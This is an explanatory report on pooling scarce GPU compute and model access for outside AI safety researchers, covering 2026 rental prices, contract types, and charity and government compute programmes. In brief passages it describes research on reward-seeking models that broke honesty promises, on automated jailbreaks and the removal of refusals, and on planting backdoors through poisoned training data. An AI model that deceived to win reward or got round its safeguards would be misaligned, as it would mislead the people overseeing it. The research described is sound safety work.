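# Pooled purchasing of scarce frontier compute for safety research: contracts, supply and priority

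## What is being bought, and why it is scarce

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the work consists of experiments on the systems themselves, which require compute and model access, and few researchers own either. Compute is processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs and is rented by the GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour). Model access is the permission and capacity to use or study a model that belongs to its developer. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other large developers have both in-house. Outside safety researchers, who work at universities, charities, small institutes and public bodies, must get both from companies, and for most of 2026 those companies had other customers waiting for the same resources.

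One proposed remedy is a *pooled purchase*, in which one body buys for several users. For example, ten research groups that each need 20,000 GPU-hours might ask a charity to buy 200,000 hours under a single contract and divide them among the groups. Vaccine buyers have pooled purchases for years. Whether this would work for safety research depends first on which of the two goods the groups want to buy.

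### GPU-hours and model access

Some experiments need GPUs but no developer's consent. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models pick up bad behaviour from reading about badly behaved AIs. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. When about 1 percent of that data was invented documents in which AIs behave well, the model chose the misaligned option in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 45 percent for the unmodified version. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100, a GPU that has served as the industry's standard unit. At $2 an hour, a rate within the range of one-year rental contracts in the first quarter of 2026, that comes to about $40,000 a model.

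Other studies of this kind use less compute but still need many GPUs at the same moment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 790 GPU-hours for a model of 1.7 billion parameters, on 80 GPUs for about ten hours, and 6,300 for one of 3 billion, on 160 GPUs for about 40 hours. A 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use only about four GPUs at a time, and that 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. That median may reflect how many GPUs researchers can get more than how many they would use. Bigger projects often rely on donated compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose model Tice and colleagues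 took as their baseline, developed its data filters on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and ran its tampering experiments on Isambard, a British public cluster.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training teaches a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes. GPUs alone would not have been enough for this study, because it needed checkpoints (versions of the model saved at successive stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research, trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to be honest 87 percent of the time when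 the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

The finding is about a change during training, so it depends on the intermediate checkpoints, which no cloud company can rent out. The paper also applies the method to gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so anyone with enough GPUs could repeat that part.

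Model access also comes in different levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it along three dimensions: access to the model itself, information about it, and time to work with it. Buyers can pay for the most common level, which is sending prompts to a released model through its programming interface (API), up to a rate limit. They can't always buy even this level of access to the newest models, because developers release some of them to only a few organisations.

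### Rental prices in 2026

GPU rental prices fell for two years before rising again. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts for an H100 at $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis is a semiconductor research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of compute, and its ranges cover the middle half of the market.

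| H100, dollars per GPU-hour | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The composite index, which blends prices from many cloud companies, hardly moved in the months when on-demand capacity ran out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, explains that sellers fix their on-demand prices and seldom change them, so a shortage reduces availability before it raises prices. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s (the H100's successor), half the providers it asked had none. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

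GPU-hour prices kept rising into the autumn. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the increase at about 30 percent for the year to May. Figures from the tracker Silicon Data, cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), show the H100 rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in early August, and the newer B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. On 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The still newer B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October, up from $4.55 a year earlier, on an index kept by the startup Liquid Compute and reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

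These series do not fully agree. Ornn Data, another tracker, recorded H100 and B200 rents falling to about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis' contract prices were rising. Two news reports of the same late-October summary of Ornn's data also disagree on the increase since January. Asianet Newsable gives 160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143 and 54 percent. The upward direction is reliable enough, but the exact percentages are not, and even their first digits may be wrong.

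The market loosened in November. SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 had fallen 10 percent in a month, the first monthly fall it had seen for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Liquid Compute's B300 index was down to $7.19 by 24 November, 7 percent below its October level but still 58 percent above the year before. Its chief executive cited new American export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing the technology outlet The Information, reports that 59 percent of participants at a trading event for GPU contracts had come to sell and 23 percent to buy. Customers with old contracts benefited little. Nvidia's finance chief said on 17 November that those renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up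 to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

The easing also depended on the size of the order. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out GPUs and rents them, wrote in early December that prices were rising for large blocks with high-quality networking and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters less. He gave no figures and was asking providers for capacity in the same exchange, so this is an interested party's impression. SpaceX's own pricing is consistent with his claim about smaller blocks. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) reported that in late November the company cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. That brought small customers closer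 to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google's parent company pay.

Safety experiments like those described above, on 80 or 160 GPUs, are in the segment where prices were falling. A pool can stay in that segment even if its total order is large by buying many small blocks, because its members do not need all their GPUs wired together.

### Who holds the compute

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025, counting both owned and rented chips. The table gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip to H100s by its peak speed at low-precision arithmetic. Each developer's share is its estimate divided by roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, the figure Epoch AI uses for the world's working total at that date.

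| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together, the five developers account for about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the world total. That total is uncertain. If new chips take two quarters to come into use instead of one, it drops to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Either way, a great deal of compute is used outside the frontier developers. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic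 rent most of what they use from such companies.

Safety researchers need very little compute compared with what these fleets provide. OpenAI's estimated fleet could supply the 20,000 H100-hours for one of Tice and colleagues' training runs in about 41 seconds. Researchers have difficulty getting compute mainly because other customers want the same hours, pay far more in total and often signed contracts earlier. The physical number of chips has little to do with it. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. Even at that quarter's rate, Anthropic would spend nearly 2,000 times as much in a year as a pool with an annual budget of $20 million.

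The developers themselves are short of compute. In spring 2026 the investor Tunguz quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company was passing up projects because it lacked compute. The shortage matters for model access because a developer that serves outside researchers has less compute left for its customers or its own experiments.

### The contracts

A buyer of compute can commit to a quantity or to a sum of money. Under a *fixed-volume contract*, the seller owes a stated number of GPU-hours at a stated price. A pool that agreed in September 2026 to buy 100,000 H100-hours at $3.85 each would receive all of them for $385,000, even if the list price changed in October.

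*Compute credits* are a prepaid or donated balance, stated in money, that can be spent with only one supplier. If the same pool had held $385,000 in Nebius credits, it could have bought 100,000 hours in September and about 85,600 after the October price increase. The holder bears the price risk, and credits do not reserve a machine.

An *advance purchase agreement* is a contract to buy goods before they exist or are available, often with money up front. A pool might pay half the price in January for hours on a cluster that the seller expects to switch on in September. The seller can use the money or the signed contract to help finance the cluster, and the pool bears some of the risk of delay. Amazon's Capacity Blocks are a similar arrangement on a small retail scale, except that the chips already exist. The customer prepays for a reserved block of GPUs. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices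 Compared* (2025) gives the price as $5.97 per H100-hour in October 2026.

In an *advance market commitment*, a buyer promises to pay any qualifying seller a set price for future goods that meet a specification. For example, a foundation could offer $3 for every H100-hour delivered to safety researchers in 2028, up to a million hours, on machines that meet a stated standard. If no company thinks the offer justifies building the capacity, the foundation keeps its $3 million and the researchers get no compute from it.

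Under a *take-or-pay* contract, the buyer pays for the contracted quantity whether or not it uses it. A pool that contracts for 100,000 hours and uses 60,000 still pays for 100,000. This is a risk for research groups, whose experiments fall behind schedule, but a guaranteed payment is also one of the few things a small buyer can offer a seller with plenty of other customers.

Under a *best-efforts clause*, the seller must try to deliver, to a standard the contract defines, but does not guarantee delivery. If a shipment of chips arrives three months late and the seller met that standard, the pool goes without its compute hours and has no claim for breach.

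A *priority clause* determines whose orders the seller fills first when it cannot fill them all. Suppose a seller owes 100,000 hours this month to a pool and 300,000 to a larger customer, but can deliver only 300,000 in total. The price per hour is the same whatever the pool's priority. If the pool ranks first, it gets all its hours. If the two share in proportion, it gets 75,000 and has a shortfall (the gap between the promised and delivered quantity) of 25,000. If it ranks second, it gets none.

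### What a pool could gain

Lower prices are the most familiar reason to buy together. SpaceX's small customers were paying more per hour than its bulk customers until the November cut. SemiAnalysis notes that cloud companies like large deals partly because a few large deals take less sales effort than dozens of small ones. A pool can ask for a share of that saving.

Pooled purchasing can also reduce the work of negotiating. Ten groups that buy separately need ten contracts, and most of the groups have nobody who knows what prepayment is reasonable or what delivery guarantee is normal. A single buyer acting for all of them can hire someone who does.

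The third possible gain is a better place in the queue, and in a market like that of February to April 2026 it is the only one that produces any GPU-hours. On-demand capacity was sold out at the posted price, so neither a 20 percent discount nor faster paperwork would have gotten researchers any. Pooling can help a little through size alone, because some of the largest cloud companies had stopped selling single servers of eight GPUs, and a group that wanted just one could not join the queue. To improve its place further, a pool has to sign early, pay early or win a priority clause.

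Unlike a discount, priority for the pool delays other customers unless the pool's money pays for capacity that would not otherwise exist, so the seller will want a reason to grant it. In the looser market of late November, when sellers were looking for buyers, the ordinary gains from bulk buying were worth something again and priority was worth less. A contract signed in a tight market may well fall due in a loose one, or the reverse.

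When only the developer holds a model, it is the only possible seller and can decline to sell. A research group that needs o3's training checkpoints can get them only from OpenAI, whereas a group that needs GPUs can try another cloud company if the first turns it down. A pool might still save effort, for instance through one agreement on security and confidentiality that covers many research groups.

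## Compute bought for safety researchers by charities and the UK government

Some safety researchers already use GPUs paid for by a charity or a government. The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, gives outside researchers free time on a computing cluster for approved work on machine learning safety. The British government reserves part of its national AI compute for its safety institute, which also leads a fund that provides cash and compute credits. These arrangements are tiny compared with the compute frontier developers have, but their operators have had to decide who gets access and whose work runs first.

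### The Center for AI Safety cluster

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes a cluster of 32 machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 256 GPUs in all. The charity rents the machines from Oracle's cloud business and shares them among many groups, which makes the cluster a pooled purchase. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so one of Tice and colleagues' training runs, at 20,000 H100-hours, would occupy the whole cluster for about ten days.

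The Center for AI Safety requires researchers to apply with a specific project, which its staff must approve in advance. It excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, even if the work also makes the model safer. A lead researcher can add up to four collaborators, and more with permission. Access lasts until one of three review dates a year (early February, June and October), when the group must report on its research to keep its access. Most approved groups have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, but the charity restricts early-career users to a few machines.

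Because there is no limit, GPUs are rationed by a scheduling program called SLURM, which ranks each waiting job by its size, how long it has waited and how much its group has used the cluster compared with the others. Large jobs rank lower, and a group that asks for more GPUs than it needs will wait longer next time. A job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff make an exception. Even with all 256 GPUs, 48 hours would cover only about a fifth of one of Tice and colleagues' runs, so the rules suit many small experiments better than one big one.

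The queue works worst just before the deadlines of the big machine-learning conferences. The charity tells users that they may be unable to reserve GPUs in those weeks and that SLURM alone may then set the order of jobs. Any pool whose members all work in one field has this problem. If eight groups each need 64 GPUs for half the year, their average demand is 256 GPUs, exactly what the cluster has. That is enough if their busy weeks are spread evenly, but if they all have the same deadlines, they need 512 GPUs in some weeks and none in others. A pool could rent extra GPUs for the rush, but in a market like that of spring 2026 it would have to book them months ahead.

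The cluster has supported about 50 papers and projects, and its users include professors at more than a dozen universities. One team found a way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models automatically. Another showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. It is hard to tell how much of this work would have happened without the cluster. In one of the listed projects, researchers with a budget of a few hundred dollars cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1 percent. Free GPUs are mainly a convenience for a project that cheap, because the researchers could have bought the compute themselves.

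New users probably can't count on getting access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster. One version of the cluster's page limits new outside applicants to people with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, has carried a notice that the charity is not accepting applications, and describes the cluster as mainly for professors because capacity is limited. *CAIS Field Building* still lists the cluster as an active project with free access, so it appears to be running for groups that already have access.

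Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, instead made compute grants for a single group, Jacob Steinhardt's at the University of California, Berkeley. A single group needs no admission rules and can plan around its own deadlines. But any GPUs reserved for it may sit idle while its members write up their results, whereas in a pool someone else would use them.

### The UK institute's reserved compute

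The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models and studies their risks. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in two national programmes. The government first promised priority access in 2023, when it announced that the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, would have priority on two new supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

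The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) went further and guaranteed the institute a dedicated track in the AI Research Resource, the national pool of AI compute. The institute decides how to use its share. The roadmap doesn't give the size of that share, and it can't be inferred from the £1.5 billion, which is the value of whole programmes that thousands of other people also use.

A second dedicated track serves companies that the government's Sovereign AI Unit sponsors. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, the medical start-up Prima Mente received one million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI through the Sovereign AI Fund. The machine has 5,448 chips and could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if it ran continuously, so this allocation was about 2 percent of a year's capacity. A similar allocation for safety research would cover several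 dozen runs like those of Tice and colleagues.

A reserved share is most valuable when the general queue is full, as Isambard's has been. In its first year the machine served about 1,000 projects and 4,000 users, and every call for access drew more requests than it could meet. The safety projects that got time included Tice and colleagues' work, a collaboration between the institute and a small outside group, Geodesic Research. In another project, the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They found that roughly 250 were enough, almost regardless of the model's size. This finding required more than one training run because it depended on comparing models of different sizes. Both cases suggest that outsiders can get time on large public machines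 by working with the institute, although it chooses its partners.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new national biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access.

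Nvidia has also pledged $50 million of compute a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. British cloud companies will deliver it to university groups in Oxford and London, among others. Because the pledge is in dollars rather than GPU-hours, the amount of compute depends on the price Nvidia assigns to each hour. At $4.50 per H100-hour, Nebius's on-demand price since October, $50 million is about 11 million hours. At $2.70, the top of the range for one-year contracts in April, it is 18.5 million.

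### The Alignment Project

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds other people's research on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The UK government announced the project in July 2025, with over £15 million, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The founding members included Canadian public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders had joined. New funding of £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, brought the total to £27 million.

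Compute is the smaller part of the fund. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud credits at the launch. If the original £15 million included those credits, compute made up at most a third of it. If AWS has not increased its gift, they make up less than a fifth of the current fund. Compute's share may be slightly higher, since the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also offers API credits, which pay for model access. Divided equally among 60 projects, £5 million is about £83,000 each.

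In the UK AI Security Institute's first round, more than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 7 percent of applicants succeeded, and the average award was around £450,000. Many winners work in fields such as economics and learning theory, where a researcher may need few GPUs, so the institute tailors the mix of cash, credits and expert help to each project.

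The members have pooled less than the single total suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score proposals by its own criteria, and Canada's contribution of up to $1 million, made through the research organisation CIFAR, is for Canadian research. The members fully share only one application process and one group of expert reviewers, which saves effort but gives the fund no bargaining power over GPU prices.

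The fund's payment rules also suit the compute market poorly. The fund normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Sellers of scarce GPUs favour customers who pay early, so a small institute with no reserves would have to borrow to prepay for a cluster, or use the AWS credits at AWS's prices.

The fund is not permanent either. In February 2026 the institute said a second round would open that summer. It now says on its page that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grants. An organisation that does not know whether it will have money next year can't easily sign the one-year contracts that were cheaper than on-demand rental.

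### Proposals to spend much more

*Just Compute*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a charity that would buy the newest chips and share them among academics and nonprofits through one simple application process. It supposes that someone could raise billions of dollars for this. The charity would support work on AI ethics and the use of AI in science as well as safety, which should attract more kinds of donors. Donors could earmark gifts for a particular field, perhaps on the condition that the charity could spend part of the money as it thought best. The charity might also be able to offer a developer something in return for model access.

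The proposal's second aim is to slow down the frontier developers by buying chips they would otherwise get. This looks hopeless at any plausible budget, so the case for the charity has to rest on the research. The chips in Isambard-AI cost around £25,000 each, according to its director in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, £1 billion would buy 40,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That is 0.25 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in use worldwide at the end of 2025, and chipmakers would respond to the extra demand by making more.

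Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wants funders to promise very large sums to individual projects. He argues that AI could become transformative within a few years and that charities are spending too slowly for that timeline. He thinks the quickest useful way to spend more is to fund safety work done by AI systems, such as probing other models for hidden failures, with grants of up to $100 million.

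In Hobbhahn's example, a team first gets $5 million for a year, $3 million of it for compute. It agrees with the funder on what result would justify more, such as a graph showing that the number of serious flaws found keeps rising with spending. If the team succeeds, it gets $14 million, and if that goes well, $108 million, of which $100 million pays for running the automated work at scale. The last two grants could be only a few months apart. An obvious danger is that a team will learn to raise the agreed number without making anything safer. Hobbhahn accepts this and would stop any programme for which no better measure was found. He also has a stake in the matter, since Apollo is building a product from its research on monitoring AI systems, one of the areas he recommends.

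A team that suddenly had $100 million might struggle to spend it on compute. At $2.70 an hour, it would buy about 37 million H100-hours, or about 4,200 GPUs running for a year. Spending it in three months would take nearly 17,000 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis found that even 64 were hard to get in spring 2026.

A pool could help by reserving capacity before anyone knows which team will qualify. Suppose a funder supports five teams and each has a 30 percent chance of reaching the last step. A single team that reserved its own GPUs would probably not need them, but there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the five will, if their results are independent. A team that runs its work on a developer's model through an API would need a higher rate limit from that developer, because reserved GPUs would not help.

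### Whether compute is the main limit

Both proposals assume that researchers could do much more with more compute. But a 2022 survey of American AI researchers, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), found that most had more pressing problems than a lack of compute. The team collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from under 2 percent of the people on their lists. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

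| Share of respondents | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| Would spend a doubled budget on it first | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agreed that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agreed that more of it would drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

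In the last two questions, "talent" means more researchers in the field. Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry for their most compute-intensive project, but were more likely to say their compute needs had grown faster than their access.

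These results are now mostly out of date. The main survey went out in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the expectation that compute would matter less in the following decade now looks wrong. The survey sampled AI researchers in general, not safety researchers. There is also a selection effect, because researchers who gave up on large models years ago will not report that a lack of GPUs is holding up their current work. One respondent said they would love more compute but had deliberately chosen projects that did not need it.

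The heaviest users of compute were an exception even in 2022. They were the most worried about getting enough, especially in academia, and had more often changed their plans because of limited compute. A pool for safety research would mainly serve heavy users like these, so it should probably not measure need by advertising free GPUs to everyone and counting the applications.

Hobbhahn's argument also implies that, if AI systems can do part of a researcher's job, money for compute buys some of the labour that respondents said they lacked. He expected this to work best for problems with a score that a machine can check, because he found the models of the time good at programming but poor at coming up with research ideas.

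### Cash or compute

A charity could give a research group money instead of compute. A reader of *Just Compute* asked why anyone should prefer credits at a charity's own data centre to dollars, which can be spent at any cloud company or on salaries. Many researchers also seem to prefer money. When Gelles and colleagues asked what government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Some explained that users know what they need better than the government does.

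AI companies and philanthropies have also pooled over $10 million in cash in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has supported independent safety research since 2023. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

The reply in the *Just Compute* discussion is that GPU-hours may be too cheap today. If AI systems become able to do valuable scientific work, an hour of compute will be worth far more. Whoever already owns GPU-hours will gain from that increase, but credits don't offer the same protection.

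In October 2025, the middle of the price range for one-year contracts was $1.70 per H100-hour, so a $40,000 grant would have paid for about 23,500 hours. By April 2026 it was $2.40, and the same grant paid for 16,700. A fixed-volume contract signed in October would have saved the group from losing nearly a third of its compute. But anyone who fixed a price in late 2023, when one-year contracts cost around $3, would have been paying far more than the market price two years later.

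A charity could reasonably give researchers cash when GPUs are easy to rent and buy GPU hours in advance when they are scarce, because cash does not move a researcher up the queue in a shortage. Credits are less flexible than cash and protect no better against price rises, but they are worth accepting when a supplier donates them. A cloud company with spare machines loses little by donating time on them, so it may give more in credits than it would in cash.

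### Ageing hardware and the people who run it

Chips go out of date and need staff to maintain them. Five of the respondents who wrote comments for Gelles and colleagues doubted that a government would keep its machines modern and well supported. Another wanted public money to go to "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware". The British government's experience supports these concerns. When it published its roadmap in July 2025, most of the country's public research computers were due to be retired within 18 months. Isambard-AI is new, but the Bristol centre that runs it has needed about 35 staff.

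*Just Compute*'s author conceded that running a data centre was probably too much overhead for a charity. Renting moves the repairs to a cloud company, along with the risk of obsolescence, at least once the contract ends. Some work remains, though. The Center for AI Safety rents its machines and still has a team that helps users, approves projects and keeps copies of popular models ready.

The age of chips has also mattered less than one would expect. The H100 went on sale in 2022, yet its rental price rose by about half between January and August 2026, so a charity that owned H100s would have seen the value of their computing time rise. A shortage caused the increase, and planning on another shortage would be rash.

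### Buying now or investing first

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the AI researcher Tom Davidson argue that most philanthropic money should stay invested until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, so that progress becomes very fast. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would make it much easier to turn money into good research. They also caution that new donors may crowd out the old ones, and that some lessons about giving money away may take years to learn, however capable the AI systems are. They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

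Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that donors should spend sooner. Manifund, a charity that runs grant programmes, reports that MacAskill's draft estimate had a large donor giving away about 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund puts the figure at 30 to 50 percent. It argues that much of the money future donors will give is already in AI companies, so it will grow as fast as money saved now. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of a year's funding today, but if that grew to $10 billion, it might supply only 1 percent of a trillion dollars later. Manifund also argues that early money gives organisations time to grow, and that people should spend while they still have influence over what AI does.

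For compute, the choice also depends on the price of a GPU-hour. If an investment grows by a factor *R* while the price grows by a factor *P*, waiting buys *R*/*P* times as many hours. With a tenfold return and a tripled price, a charity that waits gets 3.3 times as many. It should still buy now if a GPU-hour of research today is worth more than 3.3 later, which is quite possible for work that could influence how developers train their next models. With an ordinary return, waiting can buy fewer hours that are also worth less. From January to August 2026, an investment would have had to gain about 50 percent to keep up with the price of renting an H100.

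A pool can also fix the price by signing a contract now for GPU-hours in 2028, while keeping its money invested until the bills arrive. The seller would then bear the risk that the market falls and the pool can't pay, so it would probably want a deposit or a guarantee from a richer funder.

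## Government compute pools in the United States, India and Europe

A charity that wants to reserve GPU-hours years ahead may need a richer organisation to guarantee payment. Governments can pay for compute themselves, and many now provide it to researchers in all fields. Safety researchers can apply, but they usually compete with applicants from other fields, such as climate modelling and drug design. The American government relies heavily on donated capacity, the Indian government rents GPUs by tender, and European governments jointly own supercomputers.

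### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American programme that matches researchers with computing time, models and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds science and engineering research, launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024. The pilot used machines that public computing centres already had, plus donations from companies.

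CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the six public systems in the original pilot had a combined peak speed equal to about 5,000 H100s. Summit, an old supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounted for 87.5 percent of that, and the Department of Energy planned to retire it in October 2024, nine months into the pilot. When congressman Frank Lucas asked how the agencies would fill the gap, Oak Ridge's Georgia Tourassi replied that the department had in effect donated the machine. AIP, which publishes science policy news, reported that the department had kept Summit running for some months past its planned shutdown with no extra money.

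AI projects could use these systems only part of the time. CSET's estimate of the computation set aside for those projects is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100-hours, excluding 750,000 hours not yet assigned to a machine. That is enough for about 60 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, but less than 3 percent of what 5,000 H100s could supply in a year.

The cloud provider Voltage Park later promised the pilot almost as much, one million H100-hours, according to NSF. Because the gift is stated in hours, a rise in rental prices would not reduce the amount of compute. At $2.40 an hour, the middle of the range for one-year contracts in April 2026, the gift would be worth $2.4 million.

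By April 2025 the NAIRR pilot had 26 company and nonprofit partners, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, with 80 percent of the partners' resources in use. Public machines supported 266 projects and company resources supported 172, with some projects using both. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026.

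NAIRR's approval rate of more than half is not directly comparable with the Alignment Project's 7 percent, because NAIRR can approve a project and then give it less compute than its applicants requested. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that a committee with members from every supplier matches approved projects to machines and may cut a request to fit what is available. The approval rate therefore does not reflect the full shortage.

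Researchers can apply at any time with a project description of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read in a roughly monthly cycle. The reviewers judge whether the method is sound, whether the team can start at once and whether the planned experiments justify the requested hours. Applicants get an answer within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. The researchers then have 12 months to use their allocation. A smaller start-up allocation, for tests of up to three months on one system, needs only a two-week review.

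Even a three-month wait may be too long for a safety group that has just noticed a worrying behaviour in a new model. Antypas named faster access as one of the lessons of the pilot's first year. She also thought the largest projects might need consortia.

### Paused donations and the new operations center

Donors can stop giving when they have other uses for their machines. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause", while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still offering capacity. The GPU shortage may explain the pauses, since on-demand H100s sold out the next month, but companies may also have paused because researchers had used up the donated capacity.

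Nvidia's offer may have resumed since. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (September 2026), by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, describes the offer as at least four DGX machines for at least a month. Each machine has eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than Tice and colleagues needed for one of their runs.

Federal machines give the NAIRR programme a baseline supply of compute. Five public systems on Dahan and colleagues' list have a total of 1,360 H100-generation GPUs. These would supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously for NAIRR alone, but they also serve other scientists.

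In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations center with a partner in Texas. NSF expects the operations center to coordinate suppliers, run a single national portal, and train and support users. The award doesn't pay for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award therefore makes existing compute easier to use but doesn't add any.

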